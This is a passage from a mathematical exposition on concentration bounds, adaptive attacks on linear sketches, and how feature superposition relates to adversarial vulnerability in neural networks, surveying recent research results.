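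$$P\Big(\|A\|>\frac{s}{1-\rho}\Big)\le\Big(1+\frac2\rho\Big)^n\max_{y}P\big(\|Ay\|>s\big),$$

where $y$ ranges over the centres (*Finite-time Identification of Stable Linear Systems* (2020) states it as a lemma).

If the probability on the right is $e^{-E}$, the bound is useful only if the tail exponent $E$ exceeds $n\log(1+2/\rho)$, the logarithm of the covering number. For a sphere or a ball, this logarithm grows in proportion to the dimension. Halving the radius $\rho$ of the covering balls adds comparatively little, at most $0.7n$. The value of a general function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differs by at most $L\rho$ between any point and the nearest centre, so a steeper function needs smaller balls, and the argument needs a separate bound on $L$.

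### From 10,000 dimensions to 1,000

The earlier random projection from 3,072 dimensions to 300 is a Johnson–Lindenstrauss map, which nearly preserves the length of any fixed vector with high probability. Another version fills $A$ with independent normal entries of mean 0 and variance $1/k$. For $n=10{,}000$, $k=1{,}000$ and a fixed unit vector $x$, the length of $Ax$ is close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 2.2%. It is off by more than 10% about eight times in a million, and by more than 20% with probability below $5\times10^{-17}$. Summing this last bound over a trillion vectors shows that the probability of $A$ changing any of their lengths by more than 20% is less than one in ten thousand, provided we choose the vectors before drawing $A$.

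For the whole sphere, the covering bound with $\rho=\frac14$ is $9^{10{,}000}$, or about $e^{21{,}972}$. The tail exponent for a 20% error is only about 38, so the union bound works only for much larger errors. The probability that $A$ stretches a fixed vector by a factor of more than 7 is at most $e^{-22{,}054}$. Summing this probability over all the centres gives at most about $e^{-82}$, and dividing 7 by $1-\frac14$ extends the bound to the rest of the sphere. So $A$ almost certainly stretches no vector by a factor of more than 9.4.

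The true maximum is less than half of that. For Gaussian matrices, Vershynin gives a sharper result, without using a covering, that puts the largest stretch near $1+\sqrt{10}\approx4.2$. The largest stretch is the operator norm, which is a Lipschitz function of the matrix entries, so it concentrates near this value. The probability that it exceeds 4.36 is less than two in a hundred million.

At the other extreme, $A$ sends every vector in a 9,000-dimensional subspace to zero. It lengthens every vector at right angles to that subspace by a factor between about 2.2 and 4.2. A typical vector keeps its length only because these effects cancel. About nine tenths of its squared length lies in the subspace and is lost, and $A$ magnifies the squared length of the rest about tenfold. Someone who knows $A$ can subtract the part of the vector outside the subspace. This changes the vector by about 32%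 of its length, and $A$ sends the result to zero.

### Sparse vectors: a set small enough to cover

Since the condition compares the tail exponent with the size of the set, restricting the inputs can rescue the guarantee. A vector is $s$-sparse if at most $s$ of its coordinates are non-zero. The matrix $A$ has the restricted isometry property with constant $\eta$ if

$$(1-\eta)\|x\|_2^2\le\|Ax\|_2^2\le(1+\eta)\|x\|_2^2\quad\text{for every } s\text{-sparse } x.$$

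The same map from 10,000 dimensions to 1,000 illustrates this with $s=5$. There are about $8\times10^{17}$, or $e^{41.3}$, ways to choose which five coordinates may be non-zero, and each choice gives a five-dimensional space of vectors. By the Gaussian bound, $A$ changes lengths in that space by a fraction of at most $\sqrt{5/1000}+t/\sqrt{1000}$, except with probability $2e^{-t^2/2}$. At $t=10$ the failure probability is $2e^{-50}$ per choice and about 0.0003 over all choices. So $A$ very probably preserves the length of every 5-sparse vector to within 39%, including any that an adversary constructs after studying $A$. $A$ still maps a 9,000-dimensional space to zero, but that space then contains no 5-sparse vector except zero.

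In general, Vershynin proves that $k$ need only be a constant times $\eta^{-2}s\log(en/s)$. The number of measurements therefore grows with the number of non-zero coordinates, but only logarithmically with $n$. This result is the basis of compressed sensing, which reconstructs a sparse signal from few measurements. Candès and Tao proved that a convex optimization problem recovers every $s$-sparse signal exactly if the property holds for $2s$-sparse vectors with a small enough constant. The factor of two arises because two $s$-sparse signals can differ in up to $2s$ coordinates. A similar count over pairs of directions shows how many nearly orthogonal features fit into a given space. Covering arguments can also run over functions instead of inputs.

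A union bound can fail even when the uniform guarantee is true, so its failure is no evidence that a bad input exists. If the measurements are randomly chosen frequencies of a signal, the best available tail bound for each set of $s$ coordinates is much weaker than in the Gaussian case, and adding up the failure probabilities would require about $s^2$ measurements. Vershynin presents a proof that handles all the sets together and needs only about $s$ times a power of $\log n$.

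Uniform guarantees for compressed sensing are also weaker than per-input ones when a signal is only nearly sparse. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, give the example of a vector with one large entry, $\sqrt n$, and entries of $\pm1$ elsewhere. For $n=10{,}000$, the large entry is 100. With few measurements, the best uniform guarantee allows a reconstruction error proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the small entries, which is 9,999. An output of all zeros has an error of 141 and easily satisfies this guarantee. A per-input guarantee can keep the error close to the Euclidean length of the small entries, about 100, which rules out the all-zeros output.

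### The product of layer norms

The product of the operator norms of a deep network's layers also gives a uniform guarantee, but sometimes an extremely loose one. For ten independent square Gaussian matrices applied in sequence, each with entries of variance $1/n$, the product is about 1,024 when $n$ is large, because Vershynin gives the largest stretch of each matrix as about 2. Yet when $n=1{,}000$, a fixed input usually keeps its length to within about 7% after all ten.

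The largest stretch by all ten matrices together lies in between, much closer to the typical case. By the Fuss–Catalan law, a standard result in random matrix theory, it is $\sqrt{11^{11}/10^{10}}\approx5.3$ for large $n$. It would reach 1,024 only if each matrix sent its most stretched vector exactly into the direction that the next matrix stretches most, which almost never happens with independent matrices. A safe radius computed from the product is therefore about 190 times too small. The layers of a trained network are not independent, so the size of the gap there has to be measured.

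### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Many real attackers have only partial knowledge of the function. They may be unable to see it but able to query it and use each answer to choose the next input.

Theorists have studied this most precisely for linear sketches. A linear sketch replaces a vector $x$ with a much shorter list of $k$ numbers, $Ax$, which a "responder" uses to estimate some property of $x$, such as its length. Sketches are convenient for data that arrive as a stream, because $Ax$ is easy to update when one coordinate of $x$ changes. Inputs can depend on earlier answers without anyone intending harm. Hardt and Woodruff mention a shop that estimates its best-selling items from a sketch of its transactions. The shop restocks based on the estimates, and the new stock affects later sales.

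If all the queries are fixed in advance, a union bound applies. *The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) notes that a Johnson–Lindenstrauss sketch then answers a number of queries exponential in $k$, as the trillion vectors above illustrate. If the second query depends on the first answer, it also depends on $A$, so the bound for a fixed vector does not apply to it.

A cruder union bound still works when the answers are only yes or no. A questioner who follows a fixed strategy has one possible first query, two possible second queries, four possible third queries and so on. Over fifty rounds, that makes fewer than $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible queries, all fixed before $A$ is drawn. With $k = 1{,}000$ dimensions and an allowed error of 20%, the total failure probability is below 6%. The guarantee now covers about fifty queries instead of a trillion, and the number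 of queries it covers grows only in proportion to $k$.

Randomizing the answers allows more adaptive queries. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a method by Hassidim and colleagues that supports $t$ adaptive queries with about $\sqrt t$ independent copies of a sketch. Each answer combines the answers from several copies and is randomized to limit how much it reveals about $A$. If the copies share a total of $k$ dimensions, the method supports about $k^2$ queries at a fixed accuracy.

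### How the answers give the matrix away

Hardt and Woodruff proved that an attacker can defeat any linear sketch with a number of adaptive queries polynomial in $k$. The attack works even if the sketch is almost as long as the original vector and the responder has unlimited computing power and only has to say whether a vector is short or very long.

The attacker sends random Gaussian vectors. The responder sees only the part of each vector that lies in the row space of $A$, the $k$-dimensional space that the matrix does not erase. If that part is a little longer than usual, the responder is more likely to answer "long", so the vectors that get this answer tend to lie slightly closer to the row space. The attacker learns little from any one of them, but the direction in which many of them vary most lies almost entirely inside the row space. The attacker then draws new queries at right angles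 to that direction and repeats the procedure, which removes roughly one dimension of the row space per round. After at most $k$ rounds, too little of the row space remains for the responder to distinguish short vectors from long ones.

This attack uses real numbers of unlimited precision, which computers cannot store. In *Lifting Linear Sketches*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed this limitation by constructing a version that uses integer queries to break any sketch with integer entries.

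Ahmadian and colleagues reduced the number of queries to about $k^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Each of their queries has the form

$$v=w\,e_h+c\,z,$$

where $e_h$ is a single coordinate direction, $w$ is a random "signal" near 1, $c$ is a small constant and $z$ is Gaussian noise of length about 1, spread over many other coordinates. Because the length of the noise is nearly constant, the length of $v$ depends almost entirely on $w$. The responder answers $+1$ if $v$ is long and $-1$ if it is short. The attacker multiplies each noise vector by the answer it received, adds up the results and rescales the sum to length 1.

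This procedure works because the columns of $A$ that carry the noise overlap slightly with the column that carries the signal. The best estimate of $w$ from the sketch therefore contains an error $\Delta$, a linear function of the noise. For a Johnson–Lindenstrauss matrix the variance of $\Delta$ is about $1/k$, and for most choices of $h$ no other matrix makes it much smaller. An accurate responder has to answer $+1$ more often when the estimate is large, and the estimate is too large whenever $\Delta$ is positive. As a result, the product of the answer and $\Delta$ averages about $1/k$ instead of zero.

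Over $r$ queries these small contributions add up to $r/k$. The noise vectors themselves are nearly at right angles to one another, so their signed sum has length of only about $\sqrt r$. Rescaling to length 1 leaves a noise vector that causes an error of about

$$\frac{r/k}{\sqrt r}=\frac{\sqrt r}{k},$$

which reaches a constant size when $r$ is about $k^2$.

The same arithmetic explains why the usual estimators fail sooner. If the signal never varies and the threshold sits at its typical value, a responder without added randomness reveals the sign of an error of size $1/\sqrt k$ each time. The total error then grows like $\sqrt{r/k}$, so about $k$ queries suffice for an attack. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern for a sketch that identifies the largest entries of a vector. The classic estimator fails after a number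 of queries on the order of the sketch size, while a more robust one lasts for about the square of that number. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports attacks on sketches that count distinct items, using a number of queries linear in the sketch size, again when the estimator makes optimal use of the sketch.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested a simplified attack, with a constant signal, on sketches with 100 to 1,000 dimensions. The error grew like the square root of the number of queries, as the calculation predicts. Adding noise to the answers slowed the attack but made ordinary answers less accurate. The attack succeeded with inputs twice as long as the sketch, although the proof requires a length of about $k^2$. The simplified attack would have failed against a responder who knew the signal was constant, because that responder could give the same correct answer every time without looking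 at the sketch. The full attack varies $w$ to prevent this.

By the theorem, either many of the responder's answers are wrong or the best possible estimator for the attacker's queries gets the final vector wrong. A responder using a different estimator might still get the final vector right.

### The quadratic limit

Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, removed that exception. Their attack forces the actual responder to make errors for every matrix with $n>40k$. The responder may know $A$, the attack algorithm, all previous queries and the distribution of the next one, and may change strategy after every answer. Only the current input is hidden, and the responder sees just its sketch.

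The queries again combine a signal with noise, but the attacker now reshapes the noise after each round of about $k$ queries. If the round contained many errors, the attack has succeeded. If not, the answers correlated with the noise, and the attacker uses this correlation to put more noise into directions that overlap with the signal in the sketch. The total length of the noise hardly changes, so the length of each query still reflects the signal, but the signal becomes less and less clear in the sketch. Cohen and Stemmer prove that, at constant accuracy, a round with many errors must occur within about $k\log k$ rounds.

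| Attack | Queries at constant accuracy | Rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and Woodruff | polynomial in $k$ | about $k$ | queries on which the estimator in use often fails |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | about $k^2$ | 1 | many wrong answers, or an input that fools the best estimator |
| Cohen and Stemmer | about $k^2\log k$ | about $k\log k$ | close to half the answers in one round wrong |

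The table omits some logarithmic factors. No attack can force an error rate above one half on a yes-or-no question, because a responder can always flip a coin. Any attack also needs a large number of rounds, because a responder could divide the sketch into about $k/\log k$ blocks and use a new block for each round, so that what the attacker learned about one block would not help with the next.

Known defences withstand about $k^2$ queries, so the limit at constant accuracy is known up to logarithmic factors. More accurate answers reduce the number of queries the attack needs, because each answer reveals more about the overlap between the signal and the noise. If answers must be accurate to within a relative error $\eta$, the attack needs about $\eta^2k^2$ queries, or about $k$ when $\eta$ is near $1/\sqrt k$.

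### What this implies for image classifiers

Some attacks on image classifiers work in a similar way. The attacker tries small random changes to a picture, weights each one by the classifier's response and adds them up. Ahmadian and colleagues note this resemblance, and also that image networks have large linear components, especially in the early layers. They ask whether adversarial examples arise at least partly from the same accumulation of aligned noise, and suggest that adding noise unknown to the attacker, either to the input or to internal representations, might help. None of their theorems covers a trained classifier.

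Cohen and Stemmer also study an idealized model in which a fixed linear layer compresses the input and a predictor on top of it adapts to each new distribution of queries. If the predictor is the best possible one for the attacker's Gaussian queries, the paper's faster attack applies, even if the predictor adds noise to its output or rounds it. They suggest replacing the compressing layer from time to time so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. It is still not known when a predictor learned from data is close enough to this ideal for the attack to apply, or how to extend the result to non-linear representations.

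Failure also means something different for a sketch than for an image classifier. A sketch fails because it has discarded information needed for the right answer, and the input that exposes this can be any vector. An adversarial image must stay close to a picture that the classifier gets right, and a person can still see the correct label in it. The $k^2$ limit therefore does not determine how many queries an attacker needs to find a small harmful change to a given photograph.

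## Features stored as nearly orthogonal directions

A layer of a neural network can store more features than it has dimensions by storing them along directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal. This is called superposition, and it compresses features much as a linear sketch compresses a long vector. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives two ordinary cases. The image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

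Suppose a layer has $d$ dimensions and stores $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active (non-zero) on any one input. Feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$, the strength with which it is present. The state of the layer is the sum $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

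The first term is the correct value. The sum is interference, the error that other active features cause when their directions overlap with $v_j$. When $m>d$, the directions cannot all be orthogonal, so some overlaps must be nonzero.

### Typical and worst-case interference

If the directions are random, an overlap $v_j\cdot v_i$ is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, for the same reason that random noise changes a linear score so little. With $k$ other features active at strength 1, the interference is a sum of $k$ such overlaps. Their random signs make them mostly cancel, so the sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$ instead of $k/\sqrt d$.

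With $m=100{,}000$ features, $k=10$ active ones and $d=1{,}345$ dimensions, the typical interference is 0.086. A present feature reads as about 1, give or take 0.086, and an absent one as about 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them easily.

Spreading the directions more evenly would hardly reduce this. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a classical lower bound of $m(m-d)/d$ on the total squared overlap of any $m$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. In the example, the total for random directions is on average only 1.4% above this bound.

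In the worst case, an adversary who knows the directions can choose any feature $j$ and activate the ten features whose directions have the largest positive overlaps with $v_j$. Among 100,000 random directions, these overlaps are each around $4/\sqrt d$. They add up to about 1.1, so feature $j$ appears fully present although it is absent. A random choice of ten features would almost never do this.

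### A guarantee for a fixed set of features

How many dimensions a layer needs depends on whether it must handle one given set of active features or every possible set. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves the per-input version. The active features and their activations, which lie between −1 and 1, are fixed before the directions are drawn at random. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $m$ readings is then correct to within $\varepsilon$, provided that

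$$d\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

We first bound the interference in a single reading. For a fixed $v_j$ and a random $v_i$, the overlap $U=v_j\cdot v_i$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda U}\le e^{\lambda^2/2d}$ for every $\lambda$, where the right side is the value for a normal variable with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The overlaps with different active features are independent, so these factors multiply. Markov's inequality, with the best choice of $\lambda$, then shows that the probability of interference of at least $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2k)$. Summing this bound over the $m$ readings gives the formula.

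For a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula gives the 1,345 dimensions used above. The union bound covers the 100,000 features that a layer might read, but not the many possible sets of ten active features.

The theorem holds the input fixed and draws the directions at random, but in a trained network the directions are fixed and the inputs vary. Averaging turns the theorem into a guarantee about most inputs. If each set of ten fails with probability at most 0.01, then at most 1% of sets fail on average over draws of the directions, and at least nine draws in ten leave at most 10% of sets failing.

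### A guarantee for every set of features

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask for a layer whose linear readings are correct to within $\varepsilon$ for every vector of activations with at most $k$ non-zero entries. Their construction makes all pairs of directions overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$. At most $k$ terms contribute to the interference, so it stays below $\varepsilon$ even if they all have the same sign. Random vectors with entries $\pm1/\sqrt d$ have this property with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

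$$d\ge\frac{2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(2\ln m+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

In the example this is 22,105 dimensions, about sixteen times the per-input figure. This is somewhat more than necessary, because a single overlap above 0.05 does no harm on its own. One can instead apply the tail bound from Vompa's proof to every choice of ten active features, their signs and the feature to be read, and add up the failure probabilities. About 9,850 dimensions are then enough. The tail exponent $d\varepsilon^2/2k$ must exceed the logarithm of the number of choices, which is about $k\ln(m/k)$, so $d$ must again grow like $k^2$.

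No cleverer arrangement avoids this growth. Garg and his co-authors prove that $d$ must be at least a constant times $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk$ for a fixed tolerance, even if the layer reads each feature along a "probe" direction $b_j$ that differs from $v_j$. Their argument has four steps:

1. Put the responses $b_i\cdot v_j$ into an $m\times m$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, since each probe must detect its own feature, and its rank is at most $d$.
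2. A theorem of Noga Alon says that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere has high rank. If $d$ is too small, every group of about $m/4k$ features therefore contains a pair whose interference exceeds $\varepsilon/k$.
3. Draw a graph that joins every such pair. Since no large group is free of links, Turán's theorem shows that the graph has many of them, enough for some probe to respond too strongly to $2k$ other features.
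4. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign. Activating these $k$ features together produces interference above $\varepsilon$.

The bound's constant is unspecified, so we can't calculate a number for the example. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU after the probe doesn't help, because Garg and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for just deciding whether a feature is on or off.

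They also show that features can be readable even when their directions are not nearly orthogonal. Adding one large common vector to every feature direction makes all the directions nearly parallel, but probes orthogonal to that vector can still read each feature. The overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction has to be small. If all probes and directions have length close to 1 and the tolerance is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its own feature's direction, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

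### Non-linear decoding

Compressed sensing can recover every $k$-sparse vector with far fewer dimensions, a suitable constant times $k\log(m/k)$. Its decoder searches the activation vectors that would produce $h$ for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

| Guarantee | Readout | Growth of $d$ | $k=10$, $m=100{,}000$, tolerance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of features, fixed in advance | linear | $k\log m$ | 1,345 |
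| Every set | linear | $k^2\log m$ | 22,105 from pairwise overlaps, 9,850 from counting all sets |
| Every set | sparse optimization | $k\log(m/k)$ | 92 times a constant |

In the classical theorems of compressed sensing, only the directions are random. The restricted isometry property covers every sparse vector, including one an adversary chooses, so these theorems contradict the claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) that compressed sensing guarantees reconstruction under random conditions but not adversarial ones. An attack on features in superposition therefore has to exploit something the theorems don't cover, such as a readout that is too simple or an input that is not sparse.

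The next layer of a network applies a linear map and a simple non-linearity, so it cannot solve the optimization problem in one step, though several layers might approximate a solution. Vompa tested how much extra steps help an outside observer, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions out of a large learned set. On the image model CLIP, a one-step encoder accounted for 70% of the variance in the activations, and a method that picks one direction at a time accounted for 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.10 with the one-step encoder and by 0.04 with the one-at-a-time method. A different iterative method, run for 16 steps, raised the loss by 0.13, which was worse than the one-step encoder.

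For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama, and 128,000 features, the per-input formula allows 30 active features at the same tolerance and failure probability. The pairwise construction for every set allows only four, and the count over all sets allows six.

### Counting errors or forbidding them

Even for typical inputs, the required width depends on what counts as success. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*) study a layer that stores $m$ yes-or-no features along random directions and decides, for every pair, whether both are active. The layer adds the pair's two readings and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum is about 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is.

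One can require the expected number of wrong answers to tend to zero, or the probability that all answers are correct to tend to one. These sound nearly the same, but they need different widths. When $m$ is very large compared with any fixed power of $k$, the widths are:

| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors tends to 0 | $16\,k\log m$ | $4\,k\log m$ |
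| Probability of no errors tends to 1 | $8\,k\log m$ | $2\,k\log m$ |

The gap arises because the pairs share readings. Occasionally an active feature's reading is much too high, and its sums with the readings of many absent features cross the threshold. Such draws are too rare to have much effect on the probability of an error, but each produces so many errors that together they account for most of the expected number. The best threshold is above 1.5 because pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two, and so produce more extreme sums.

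For $k=10$ and $m=100{,}000$ the difference is small. With the threshold at 1.5, the formulas that Li and colleagues give before taking the limit yield widths of about 2,210 and 1,930 dimensions. With the best threshold, the widths are about 1,380 and 1,260. All four figures assume that the active features are chosen at random, so they don't apply when an adversary chooses them.

### Trained directions

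The upper bounds above use random directions, which training does not produce. Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed this in 2022 with the toy models that most later work has used. These networks are trained to compress a list of sparse features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it with one linear map, a bias and a ReLU. After training, the directions of many features formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

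An opposite pair stores two features in one dimension as $h=a_1-a_2$. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. The decoder outputs ReLU$(h)$ for the first feature and ReLU$(-h)$ for the second, which is exactly right unless both are active, as happens on average once in 10,000 inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout can explain at most half of the variance of either feature.

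Three features at angles of 120° in a plane work in a similar way. If one is active, it causes only negative interference in the other two, which the ReLU removes. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and $h$ is the same as when none are active, so no decoder can tell these inputs apart.

The directions a network learns also depend on which features occur together. In the experiments of Stevinson and colleagues, features that were often active at the same time had directions that interfered little with each other. Shi and colleagues describe other toy models in which correlated features move closer together and reinforce each other's readings. In both cases, typical interference in a trained network may be lower than $\sqrt{k/d}$. Vompa's theorem does not apply directly, because it requires the directions to be independent of the activations. The lower bound of Garg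 and colleagues does apply, because it holds for any arrangement of directions. It implies that a layer narrower than the bound gives wrong readings for some sparse combination of features, but perhaps no small change to a real image produces that combination.

### Small changes to many features

An attacker need not activate a few features strongly. Suppose someone can change all $m$ activations slightly, by amounts with total Euclidean length $\eta$. The most effective choice makes each change proportional to $v_j\cdot v_i$, and it shifts the reading of feature $j$ by

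$$\eta\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}(v_j\cdot v_i)^2}\approx\eta\sqrt{\frac md}.$$

With 100,000 features in 1,345 dimensions, the factor $\sqrt{m/d}$ is about 8.6. A change in the activations of total length 0.06 can therefore move the reading by 0.5, although no single activation changes by more than about 0.001. A random change of the same length would typically move it by 0.0016. This is the familiar attack on a linear score, applied to feature activations, and here it moves the reading $\sqrt m$ times as far as random noise does.

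If the directions were orthogonal, moving the reading of feature $j$ by 0.5 would require changing feature $j$ itself by 0.5. In superposition, coordinated changes to many unrelated features can move the reading by the same amount. A negative bias can remove ordinary interference by setting small readings to zero, but the coordinated changes add up to a reading too large for the bias to remove. Real attackers change pixels, however, and may not be able to adjust every feature independently that way.

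### Attacks on toy models

Elhage and colleagues found that this attack works on their toy models. Shi and colleagues reported that vulnerability to perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input length more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was active from 10% to 100% of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally easier to attack. With the original attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability to a gradient attack dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, but Gorton and Lewis argue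 that this should have weakened the trend, because fewer active features leave fewer active ReLUs for an attack to use.

They then reversed the experiment by training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension at a given sparsity. In the pair of models they examined in detail, the ordinary model had twice the average interference of the robust one. Some robust models were harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition.

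In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) reproduced the reduction in superposition in similar models and traced it to adversarial training discarding features. In one test, 30 of the 100 features were strong (multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (multiplied by 0.2). Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

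That result was almost inevitable. Under Elimadi's protocol, the attack could change an input by roughly 0.9 to 1.4 (a tenth of the average input length), while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker could therefore completely erase or imitate any weak feature, so a model gains little from storing such features. The test shows that dropping fragile features lowers superposition, but it doesn't show that interference made them fragile.

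### Measuring superposition in real networks

Researchers do not know the true features of a real network, so they estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet-18 that others had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations from a fixed number of directions. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis. But the activations of robust networks may be easier to compress for another reason, for example because these networks respond less to fine detail.

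They also counted active features on 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, as expected if attacks work by activating many features slightly. A one-step gradient attack raised it only to 128. An autoencoder may also need more directions for any activations unlike those it was fitted to, so the larger count alone does not show how the attack worked.

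Another measurement conflicts with the claim that robustness always goes with less superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports estimated feature counts for networks trained with PGD attacks of increasing strength. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell in the early layers but rose sharply in the deeper ones. This pattern was weaker in narrower versions. Either adversarial training can add features when the network has room for them, or at least one of the two proxies does not track superposition well.

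### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown features by studying the final layer of a classifier. Each class $c$ has a vector $w_c$ in the weights, and its score is $w_c\cdot h$, so they can calculate the overlaps between class vectors directly.

The first experiments use an artificial task. The input is a list of numbers divided into one block per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network has to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and it still classifies with more than 95% accuracy. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's prediction without changing the correct class, which is recomputed from the altered input.

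If the matrix $W$ maps the input to the compressed layer, the best perturbation for raising the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ is proportional to

$$W^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

In the trained networks, the inputs for any third class $c$ pointed in roughly the same direction as $w_c$. The attack therefore changes those inputs in proportion to the overlap of $w_c$ with $w_t-w_s$. An attack that turns class 2 into class 6 also alters the evidence for classes that seem unrelated to either.

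PGD found perturbations close to this prediction. Their average cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about zero. The agreement is expected because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores.

Two networks whose class vectors differ only by a rotation have the same best attack, so attacks should transfer between networks whose class vectors overlap in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs for different classes were correlated, trained networks from different random starting points, and compared 45 pairs of networks for each condition. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangements of class vectors differed widely, and 5% of attacks transferred. When each class's inputs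 were correlated with those of one partner class, 33% transferred. A correlation pattern across all the classes produced nearly the same arrangement every time, and 98% transferred.

When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, so that no compression was needed, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The class vectors were orthogonal and each score measured the sum of its own block, so any change to the input that changed the prediction also changed the correct answer. This is possible because the correct answer in this task is a comparison of linear sums, which a network can represent exactly, whereas image classification has no such exact solution.

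### Vision transformers

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and placed a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's effect on each class score, estimated from the gradients at the pixels, with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class vectors alone. They left out the original class and the class the network predicted after the attack, since the two values would agree automatically for those classes. The table shows the average correlation between the estimated and predicted effects.

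| Dataset | Dimensions = 0.2 × classes | 0.3 × | 0.5 × | 1 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The narrowest layers greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, where two dimensions gave 58.7% and ten gave 89.3%. But a similar pattern appeared without any narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

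The overlaps thus predict which other classes an attack disturbs. This follows partly from the chain rule, since the gradient for each class is its vector $w_c$ passed back through the same earlier layers. The evidence that the overlaps make the network easier to attack is weaker. Shi and colleagues note that the adversarial robustness of the CIFAR-10 transformers stayed low and roughly flat as the width of the layer changed. If interference between classes were the main weakness, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten should have improved robustness.

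Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and in a network with ample width that may not be superposition. A classifier with a single linear score has no superposition, yet it is far more sensitive to an attack than to random noise.

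## Networks with random weights

Before training, the weights of a neural network are usually random. Such a network computes nothing useful, but it is simple enough that researchers can use the same concentration inequalities to prove that it is stable under noise and fragile under attack. In these theorems, the weights are random and the input $x$ is any fixed vector, so the theorems need no assumption about the data.

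Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell=1}^k a_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell\cdot x).$$

Each of the $k$ neurons has a weight vector $w_\ell$ with $d$ independent normal entries of mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so its length is close to 1. The coefficient $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $\psi$ is an activation function such as ReLU. The input has length $\sqrt d$, which is typical for a vector with entries of size about 1, so each $w_\ell\cdot x$ is a standard normal variable. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class, and an attack succeeds if it changes that sign. Only this changed-prediction definition applies here, because there are no correct labels to compare the predictions with.

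### One gradient step

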